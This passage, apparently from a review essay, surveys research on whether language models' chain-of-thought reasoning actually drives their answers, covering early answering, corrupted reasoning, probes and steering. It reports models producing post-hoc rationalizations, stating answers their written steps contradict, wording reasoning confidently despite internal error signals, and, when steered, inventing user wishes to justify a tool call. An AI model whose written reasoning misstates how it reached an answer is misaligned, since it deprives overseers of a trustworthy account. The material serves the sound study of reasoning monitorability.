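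They then checked whether the text before the settling point matters more than the text after it. Using gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, they changed some of the numbers in the reasoning by 1 to 5, up or down, and forced a new answer. When they corrupted 20 percent of the numbers before the settling point, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they corrupted the same share after it. At 50 percent corruption, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

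The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much more the answer depends on the earlier text than on the later text. When the researchers corrupted the later numbers, the model could still see the intact earlier reasoning, but when they corrupted the earlier numbers, they removed everything that followed, so the model had no intact second half to recover from. Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text also changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of that text as having "little to no impact" on the answer.

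### An agent choosing where to move

Early answering also works on actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It reasoned before each move, then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately.

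The forced choice typically stopped changing 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit statement of the chosen move, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the text would therefore usually think the decision came later than it did.

The agent's preferences settled more gradually than the answers in the mathematics experiment, even though the model was the same. Averaging over many abrupt decisions can only partly explain this, because the preferred move changed six times per decision on average before it settled. The two studies also define settling differently, one by the largest rise in confidence and the other by the last change of preference, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

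Okcu and colleagues also tested how firmly the model had settled on its choice by adding a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When the probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases. An answer can therefore be stable because nothing in the remaining text challenges it, even though the model would abandon it if challenged.

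### Checking that finds nothing

Reasoning after the answer stops changing may be a check rather than rationalization. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still checked it. Early answering can show that the later reasoning left the answer unchanged, but not whether it would have corrected a wrong answer.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Between 54 and 64 percent of the tokens came after the answer had stopped changing, depending on the set of problems. In chains that ended with a wrong answer, 59 percent of the tokens came after that point and did not correct the mistake.

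Stopping each chain where its answer settled would, by definition, have preserved every answer, but that point can be identified only in hindsight. When Lorup instead stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on one set of problems and 9.2 on the harder one, because the model would have corrected some of those answers had it continued. The same kind of text that changes nothing in one chain can therefore correct the answer in another.

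Later reasoning seldom corrects a wrong first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer to mathematics problems. More than 90 percent of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This later text used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would help more. Much of the later text is therefore probably repetition, though some of it does correct errors.

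A model's confidence can change during reasoning even when its answer doesn't. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the probability of the final answer through each chain, mostly on questions of common sense and informal logic. Reasoning changed the initial answer in 65 percent of cases for models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, but in only about 25 percent for ordinary chat models and for models trained directly to reason. For QwQ-32B, one of the models trained directly to reason, the probability moved noticeably even when the answer stayed the same. The model may have considered alternatives and returned to its first choice.

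The same study shows why a settled answer is poor evidence about *explanatory* faithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to the prompts, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some models, reasoning that never mentioned the cue steadily raised the probability of the cued answer. In others, the cued answer was likely from the start and stayed so, even when the reasoning stated that the model was following the cue. In the earlier chemistry example, early answering could show whether the model favored B before or only after it wrote about sand, but neither result would show that the user's remark was responsible.

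The forced answer is also an imperfect measure of the model's state. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forcing an answer with letting the model continue from the same point. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, which equals −50. After 10 percent of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave 50 when forced, but reached −50 in all eight attempts when allowed to continue. A test that forces an answer can therefore make the model seem to settle on its answer later than a test that lets it continue.

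Wang and Zhu take this to mean that the model has the answer before it can produce it. They estimate that 52 to 88 percent of reasoning tokens come after the answer is recoverable. But a model that continues may keep reasoning and work out an answer it didn't yet have. A student who has written one line of a familiar proof will probably finish it correctly, but that doesn't make the remaining lines unnecessary. Wang and Zhu's estimate is better read as a measure of how predictable success is than of how much reasoning is post hoc.

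### What this means for a frozen chain

A frozen chain can contain a part that the answer depended on and a part that it didn't, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. In the train example, the first three sentences took the model from $180 to $120, and the fourth only stated the result. If the model had then rechecked the ticket prices for another page, the frozen chain would have included that page too.

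The wording of the reasoning doesn't reliably show when the answer stops changing either. Lorup searched the reasoning for explicit statements of the answer and treated everything after the first one that wasn't later changed as unnecessary. This identified only 5 to 11 percent of the tokens, far less than the forced answers did. To find where the answer stops changing, an auditor needs the original prompt and access to the same model, so they can rerun it on shortened versions of the chain. They can run the same test on an ordinary log if it is complete and nobody has altered it.

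A developer could try to commit to only the useful part of the reasoning by stopping the model when its answer seems to have settled. The record would be shorter, and a larger share of it would have affected the answer. But as Lorup's stopping rule shows, the developer would sometimes stop the model before it corrected a mistake.

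## Altering the reasoning to see whether the answer follows it

A corruption test changes what the reasoning states, rather than removing some of it as early answering does, and checks whether the answer changes too. In the train example, a researcher could change the second sentence from "Three children pay $60" to "Three children pay $90". The total would then be $170, or $150 after the voucher. If the model answers $150, it used the altered figure. If it still answers $120, it got that figure some other way, for instance from the ticket prices in the question.

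A researcher can have the model continue from the altered sentence, which lets it correct the mistake by writing, "Wait, children pay half, so that should be $60." Alternatively, the researcher can rewrite the later sentences to match the mistake and ask for the answer immediately, without letting the model add any reasoning. The model then has to either answer $150 or contradict the text.

### Mistakes, paraphrases and filler

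In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one sentence of each chain to contain a mistake, then had the original model write the rest and answer. One problem asked what share of a population owns at least four TVs, given that 30 percent own a TV and 24 percent of those own four or more. The correct answer is 7.2 percent. The altered sentence changed 24 percent to 20 percent, and the model calculated 6 percent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, though 7.2 percent is slightly closer. Their score counts any change of answer, whether or not the mistake implies the new answer.

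They scored the results by the area over the curve, as they had for early answering. The scores ranged from 0.52 for algebra word problems (AQuA) to 0.07 for easy science questions (ARC Easy). Every task scored higher than it had under early answering, probably because a mistake, unlike a missing sentence, points toward a different answer. Some answers may also have changed only because the model wrote a new continuation. Bentham and colleagues' objection that such scores partly track accuracy applies here too. In the same year, Leo Gao reported in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* that models sometimes seemed to ignore parts of their reasoning, and that larger models seemed to do so more often.

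Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways reasoning could help even if its visible content didn't matter. The extra tokens might give the model more room to compute, so the researchers replaced the chain with strings of dots of various lengths, which didn't improve accuracy on any task. The wording might also carry information that people can't read, so they had a language model paraphrase the start of each chain before the original model continued. Accuracy stayed about the same.

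The paraphrasing result doesn't hold for newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open reasoning models in seven ways, on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. The models then continued from the altered text. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false facts, random characters or passages from Wikipedia.

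The likely reason is that the paraphrases sounded more certain. About 15 percent of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, compared with 7 percent in the paraphrased text and 8 percent in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote less after a paraphrase. So the wording affected the answer without carrying any hidden message. A developer who wants to commit to a chain of thought would have to keep its exact words, because a paraphrase can change the answer even when it preserves the argument.

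### Changing one number in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, ran a more controlled corruption test. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, a task that the model might manage without writing out any steps. They put its reasoning into a standard form and made 256 chains that differed only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the main part reads:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

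The researchers changed one number in the reasoning and checked the model's next result. If they change the second 511 to 611, for example, a model that relies on that number should continue with 641. The model followed the altered value only 39.3 percent of the time, on average, across five steps. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum after "So the sum is", it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original number otherwise.

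Kang and colleagues conclude that at least half the time the model had already settled on its answer independently of the chain. This conclusion is too strong, because the altered chain still contained 541 + 5, from which the model could have worked out 546 again. Their follow-up results also suggest that it is too strong. In the example, 511 appears twice, once as a result and once as the start of the next addition. The table shows how often the model followed the altered value at that addition.

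| What the researchers changed | Model followed the altered value |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The results were similar for the final answer. Changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the answer, but changing the last two changed it 99.2 percent of the time. So the model almost always followed the text when the nearby numbers agreed. When they disagreed, Kang and colleagues think it mostly relied on what it could calculate from the original question. A low score in this test therefore partly reflects how the model resolves a contradiction that the researchers introduced.

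The model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered number at the same step, so the percentages also don't divide the chains neatly into genuine and post-hoc reasoning. Two processes seem to have been running at once, one using the nearby text and the other using something else, with the balance between them varying from sum to sum.

### What the model does when it may continue

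Kang and colleagues then let the model finish each altered chain. Two people labeled 60 of the responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled all 3,072. The responses fell into four groups.

| Response | Example | Human labels | Automated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model points out the error and fixes it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: the error carries through to a wrong answer | 252 + 175 comes out as 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
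| Recovery: the model adds a step that makes the error harmless | 252 + 175 becomes 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: the steps lead to a wrong sum, but the model states the right one | The steps reach 601, then "So the sum is 901" | 13.3% | 6.0% |

We would expect correction and follow-through if the model were using its reasoning. Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs of justification, in which the model bends or ignores the text to reach an answer it already has. Override is the clearer case, since steps that lead to 601 can't have produced 901.

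Recovery is less clear evidence that the model already knew the answer. The altered chain replaced 100, the first part of 175, with 500, and the model corrected the calculation by subtracting 325. This odd step may be a repair, because the model could have worked out 325 from the question, as 500 − 175, without knowing that the final sum was 427.

Kang and colleagues point out that corrections are ambiguous too. The model may write the same "Wait" either because 112 + 100 plainly isn't 812 or because it already has the final sum and 812 doesn't lead there.

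Scoring a corruption test by the final answer alone also fails to distinguish two of the four responses, correction and override. Both end in the original answer, so Lanham and colleagues' score would count both against the reasoning. But a correction shows the reader why the answer is right, whereas an override leaves text that supports a different answer from the one the model gives.

### How an alteration changes the model's use of the text

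The model's tendency to notice errors is a problem for the whole method. The model may rely on its written steps in normal use and stop only when something looks wrong. A corruption test would then show little dependence because the corruption itself had removed it.

Kang and colleagues tested this at the second addition, 511 + 30 in the example. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each updating the internal state from the layer below. The researchers replaced the number's internal state at a single layer with the state from a run with a different number, leaving the text unchanged. The model tended to follow the altered value when they did this between layers 5 and 19, but mostly gave the original result when they did it earlier or later.

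A change in the late layers probably fails because the model has nearly finished computing the result. Failures in the early layers are more informative because they suggest that the first few layers detect a mismatch and that the model then draws on other parts of the text. A change in the middle layers comes after that check.

The researchers next examined which earlier tokens the model's attention drew on. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums, both with and without an altered number, and imposed these patterns on the 256 altered chains. If the model normally relies on the preceding number, patterns from unaltered chains should make it follow the altered number too.

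| Attention during the altered step | Model followed the altered value |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered sums | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered sums | 73.3% |

Fixing attention to patterns from altered sums did not raise the rate, so the jump to 73.3 percent can't be a side effect of fixing attention itself. More likely, the model ordinarily relies heavily on the preceding number and shifts its attention elsewhere when that number conflicts with the rest of the text.

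Kang and colleagues also subtracted from the model's internal state a direction that other researchers had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, as if it had removed some of the model's doubt about the altered number. They consider the result inconclusive because altered numbers didn't normally shift the internal state in that direction.

The evidence is strong for the step that copies the finished sum but weaker elsewhere. Patterns from unaltered sums generally made the model follow the alteration more often, but at the copying step they made it do so less often. With other prompts, and with a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, most steps depended on the preceding number either almost always or almost never. Three-digit addition is also easy enough that a model could get the result another way, which it may not be able to do on a harder problem.

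Corruption tests can err in the other direction as well. Cox and colleagues tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question that the models had answered correctly. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models seldom needed their reasoning. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms in historical statements, even though reasoning had raised average accuracy on that task by only about one percentage point.

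Kang and colleagues' model followed its chain of thought less when the chain was altered than it probably does otherwise. Cox and colleagues' models followed a misleading chain on questions where they hadn't needed their own. So whether a model follows or ignores an altered chain doesn't reliably show how its answer depended on the original, which is the chain a reader of a committed record sees.

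### Whether a model should follow a bad chain

In the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether following an altered chain is desirable. The writer imagines a psychology experiment in which someone is asked what language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine takes control of the person's voice and makes them say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then lets go just before the last word of "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". An honest person would say "French", contradicting what the machine made them say, and a corruption test would count that answer as unfaithful.

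A model trained to be helpful and honest faces the same choice when a researcher puts a mistake in its reasoning. On an easy question, it can follow the altered text only by giving an answer that contradicts its own knowledge. It would also never have written that text, so its response may reveal little about the reasoning it does write. According to the essay, larger models may score worse on these tests because more questions are easy for them. Lanham and colleagues had already proposed this explanation.

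Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They accept that ignoring a faulty chain can improve accuracy, but they want people to be able to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. That requires the answer to match the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. If the text argues for Italian and the model answers French, a monitor who read only the text would have expected Italian.

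Their scoring avoids part of the objection by giving models credit for explicit corrections. They inserted misleading steps into the reasoning of six open models, for example by restating a multiple-choice question's options with the letters shifted. A model passed if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. It failed if it kept its conclusion without commenting on the step.

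By this standard, the models passed between 46 and 58 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions and between 49 and 68 percent on questions about global facts. Pass rates depended heavily on how the inserted step was phrased. On the science questions, QwQ-32B passed about 40 percent of the time when the shifted options appeared as ordinary reasoning, but about 69 percent when they appeared as a second thought. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue their earlier line of reasoning.

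I think both sides are right about different things.

Saying "French" is the better behavior, and it is also evidence that the answer didn't depend on the text. A low score on a corruption test is a reason to be wary of treating the text as the basis for the answer, but not a reason to call the model deceptive.

The objection matters more for frozen reasoning than for reasoning that the model can continue, because a model that detects a mistake in frozen text can only repeat it or depart from the text without explanation. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, models that could keep writing usually recovered from alterations, often by expressing doubt, as in "Wait, no, that's not quite right." After five successive wrong steps, with reasoning between them, the two strongest models were still right more than 99 percent of the time. The models could already solve these problems, which makes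 recovery easier, but their corrections were visible in the text.

Letting a model correct its chain of thought until it is frozen helps only if the model writes the corrections down. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a chain of thought was correct. The probe scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier using only surface features of the text scored 0.59. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 they gave correct ones.

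The probe already scored 0.79 after the first step, when many of the errors had presumably not yet occurred, so it may partly be detecting how hard the question is for the model. Using the signal to correct the errors also failed. Still, a chain's wording can evidently be confident when the model's internal state indicates trouble, and freezing the chain would preserve that wording.

Freezing the draft reasoning doesn't necessarily stop the model from reasoning further. Many reasoning models write an explanation alongside their final answer, and Xiong and colleagues found that this explanation often added reasoning that wasn't in the draft. They detect the explanation's influence by comparing the usual answer with one that the model must give immediately. If a developer freezes the draft but allows a free-form explanation afterwards, the answer can still change. That could be useful if the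 model had to state where it rejected the draft and both texts were kept.

### Influence without explanation

An answer may change with every alteration to the reasoning and still depend on something the reasoning leaves out. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments with misleading cues, some chains moved a model toward the cued answer without mentioning the cue, while others acknowledged the cue as a reason but had little effect on the answer. In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, chains that acknowledged the cue as a reason moved the model toward the cued answer in much the same way as chains that didn't.

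Lewis-Lim and colleagues' measure of influence has a weakness. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, confidence often rose sharply at the last step, which they read as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But a last step that only states the answer would produce the same rise.

Corrupting the chain of thought can't reveal a reason that is missing from it, such as the user's remark in the chemistry example, because there is no sentence about that reason to corrupt.

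A test from September 2026 looks inside the model instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models of up to 9 billion parameters answer the same questions directly and after reasoning, and kept the questions on which both answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They identified the features active at the answer in both runs, removed these shared features from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

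Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared features did support the answer. But the amount of overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-average overlap were only 8 percent more likely than expected to show an above-average effect. Some features that mattered to the answer also had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

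Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence of faithfulness. Unlike a corruption test, however, Δp measures how much the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning. A model that chose its answer immediately and then rationalized it could have many such features. If the user's remark made our model favor B both with and without reasoning, the shared features might include one for deferring to the user. Removing that feature would lower the probability of B and so raise the faithfulness score, even though the reasoning never mentions the user.

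This may also explain why larger models generally scored higher on Wang and colleagues' test, although Lanham and colleagues found larger models less faithful on most tasks. A model that can answer without its reasoning tends to ignore a mistake inserted into that reasoning, which lowers its score on a corruption test. This ability doesn't lower its score on Wang and colleagues' test, which considers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning.

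## Answers already settled inside the model before it reasons

A model may favor an answer before it writes any reasoning. Researchers can test for this with early answering, which means asking for the answer at that point, but the request adds text to the prompt and gives the model a little more computation. A less intrusive method is to examine the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, as it finishes reading the prompt. Researchers train a probe on those numbers to predict the answer the model will give after reasoning.

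Cox and colleagues did this with the five small chat models whose reasoning they also removed and replaced. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the colon. By then the model had processed the whole question but had written nothing.

### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

At any one layer, the activations at a token form a long list of numbers, or vector. Cox and colleagues took 500 training questions for each task and sorted them by whether the model eventually answered yes or no. Averaging the vectors in each group gives μ_yes and μ_no, and the probe is the difference between these means:

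w = μ_yes − μ_no

The score for a new question with activations x is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

This example uses vectors with two entries, though real activation vectors have thousands. If μ_yes is (3, 1) and μ_no is (1, 1), then w is (2, 0). A question with activations (4, 3) scores 0.8 and one with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to end in a yes.

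The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than a random question it will answer "no". At 0.5 the probe is no better than chance, at 0.7 it ranks 70% of such pairs correctly, and at 0.99 it ranks 99% correctly.

The table gives the range across the five models for each task. It also shows how much reasoning raised average accuracy and how often answers changed when the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with a misleading version.

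| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

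The probes predicted the model's own answer, not simply the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67 percent of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that predicted the correct answer instead would have misranked many of the questions the model got wrong.

Cox and colleagues expected the weaker results on logical deduction because the models have to work out the order of several objects and probably do much of this in writing. But in the removal test, two of the Qwen models with probe AUCs of about 0.7 on this task kept their answer in all 50 cases when an ellipsis replaced their reasoning. The test used only questions they had answered correctly, which may have been the easier ones. Still, a model can evidently give an answer without its reasoning even when a simple probe has trouble predicting that answer.

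### Pushing the model toward the other answer

A probe may pick up something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test for influence, researchers use steering, which adds the probe's direction back into the model's activations as it writes:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes toward yes and a negative one toward no. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

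Any large disturbance can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore also steered the models equally strongly in random directions orthogonal to w. Random steering changed up to about half the answers, but steering along w always changed more. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, which random steering affected less.

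In one example, a model had correctly classified a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible because it described him doing something from another sport. When the researchers steered the model toward answering yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from a false premise. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

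Steered responses most often showed both of these faults at once. In a random sample of 200, an automated judge found both faults in 108 responses, only the first in 47, and only the second in 40. The combination became more frequent as the steering got stronger.

False premises alone don't show that the answer came first. Steering might have changed what the model wrote about Messi, and that text might then have changed the answer. Cox and colleagues cite the limes case as evidence against this explanation, since nothing in that text supported the new answer. But they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so steering could have changed those last few tokens directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Without that test, the experiment shows that steering along a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer, but not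 that the model's state at the colon normally determines it.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar effect in three model families. A direction in the models' activations at the end of each answer option indicated whether they treated that option as correct. Steering along this direction made the models write reasoning in support of the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics.

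### An early answer that later text can override

The two right-hand columns of the table show that the models seldom needed their reasoning but often followed a misleading version of it. The misleading version was a lightly edited copy of the model's own reasoning and never stated the conclusion it implied. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning the model has it before reasoning but can still give it up.

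How predictable an answer is is also a poor guide to how easily misleading reasoning can change it. The probes predicted answers almost perfectly on both anachronisms and social behavior, but misleading reasoning changed at least 52 percent of each model's answers on anachronisms and at most 38 percent on social behavior.

For these models, an answer is "settled" if it will stay the same unless the reasoning produces an objection to it. A model may rarely produce such an objection when it writes its own reasoning, particularly if the early answer influences what it writes.

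### Deciding whether to use a tool

Reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length before answering, also seem to settle some decisions early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested two of them on whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained probes to predict this decision from the activations just before the first token of reasoning. The probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

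Predictability dropped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time. This agreement is high, but the models' decisions may still have changed in a substantial minority of cases.

The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool. According to the paper's summary, this flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions. The table shows the results for the strongest steering, with 100 examples in each direction.

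| Model and test | Tool call abandoned (%) | Tool call added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool use. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward tool use, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

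That kind of rationalization was typical when the push added a tool call. On When2Call, two automated judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's flipped decisions. In 53, the model had invented facts, settings or wishes the user never expressed. In the other five, it had noticed a reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it. When the push was away from tool use, the flipped responses more often showed long hesitation.

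Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models can encode a choice before they deliberate, but one of their comparisons suggests that deliberation still plays a part. On When2Call, the strongest steering toward a tool call flipped 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned and 29 percent with reasoning switched off. If the decision were complete before the reasoning began, we wouldn't expect reasoning to double the effect. The steering probably worked partly through what the model wrote, although a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on.

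### Easy recall and hard science

The probe in *Therefore I am. I Think* shows what the model leans toward, but not whether a reader of the reasoning could have seen it too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe and a reader could detect in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by showing the text so far to another language model. They told this other model to name an answer only if the text indicated one, and not to solve the question itself.

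A simple probe on a single token was useless partway through a chain of thought. Its accuracy was at most 31.85 percent on four-option questions, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary published by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work. The researchers instead used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to draw on. It averaged 87.98 percent accuracy across all positions on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall.

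The researchers measured how far the text lagged behind the model's internal state by comparing how quickly the probe's and the outside reader's accuracy rose along the chain. If the probe's accuracy climbs by 0.1 from start to finish and the outside reader's climbs by 0.5, the gap is roughly 0.4. A large gap means the text gradually revealed an answer that was available inside the model much earlier.

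| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall (MMLU) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, recall (MMLU) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1, with all three methods starting near chance and improving together, but it only halved for gpt-oss-120b. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, smaller models' answers to the recall questions were harder to read at the start, presumably because those models had more left to work out.

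Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was above 90 percent from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in an answer based on the language's older syntax rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

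Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "performative". Goodfire explains that the word isn't meant to suggest deception, since training rewards reasoning for leading to correct answers, not for informing a reader. The researchers also found that expressions of doubt or sudden realization were about half as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence started above 90 percent and stayed there. They take this as a sign that such expressions are genuine. But the result follows partly from the definition, because a response in which the model switched answers could not have counted as confident throughout.

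### Arithmetic worked out along the way

The strongest evidence against answers being settled early comes from problems that a model can't solve by recall. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used small algebra puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model first writes that B is 5, then that A is 1 + 5, and finally that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable, and recorded the best accuracy before and during the chain of thought.

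Before the chain began, no probe on Qwen2.5-7B could identify the final answer more than 36 percent of the time. On puzzles that took at least two calculations, the best probe was right about 22 percent of the time. During the chain, accuracy rose to between 95 and 100 percent. Probes could reliably identify the intermediate value B first and the final answer later, in the order in which the model wrote them. Eight other models showed the same pattern on the puzzle above. Probes could sometimes identify intermediate values before the chain began, about half the time for B in Qwen2.5-7B, so the models may have begun the calculation while reading the question.

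Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the model's internal states with states from a puzzle that had different numbers. Replacing states from the chain could change the final answer to that of the other puzzle, but replacing states from the question had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the last few equations, which suggests that the question had little direct influence on it.

This part of the experiment was somewhat biased toward finding that the answer depends on the chain. The researchers kept the chain's wording fixed while they made the replacements, so "1 + 5" stayed just before the answer whatever they did to the question. They deliberately did not examine whether the model's earlier state shapes what it writes in the chain. They also showed the model three worked examples in the required format, which ordinary users rarely do. The conclusion that reasoning chains are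 "faithful reflections" of a model's computation is well supported for these puzzles, but it wouldn't apply to a question about Messi.

Kudo and colleagues explain the conflict with Cox and colleagues' results similarly. Three of Cox's tasks can be answered from general knowledge, while logical deduction, where the probes were weakest, requires working out the answer. The results from DeepSeek-R1 also fit this explanation. It is less clear whether Cox and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, fit. Its answers were less predictable than the chat models' on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect even on that task. Either the model's early leaning toward an answer had little influence on its final answer, or this form of steering doesn't work on that model.

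### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

A probe can also predict the answer from information in the question, even if the model hasn't decided anything yet. For example, some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and a probe that detected this could predict "no tool call." *Why2Speak* (2026) checked for this by comparing probes of a model's decision with a text-only predictor, which had an AUC of 0.631. The probes scored about the same, 0.64 to 0.68, through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. Without the text-only comparison, 0.68 might have looked like evidence of an early decision.

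A probe applied partway through a chain of thought may pick up the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where a model mentions wrong candidates before reaching its answer. They trained two probes on the token just before the first wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to be mentioned 96.6 percent of the time. The other identified the final answer only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent by chance.

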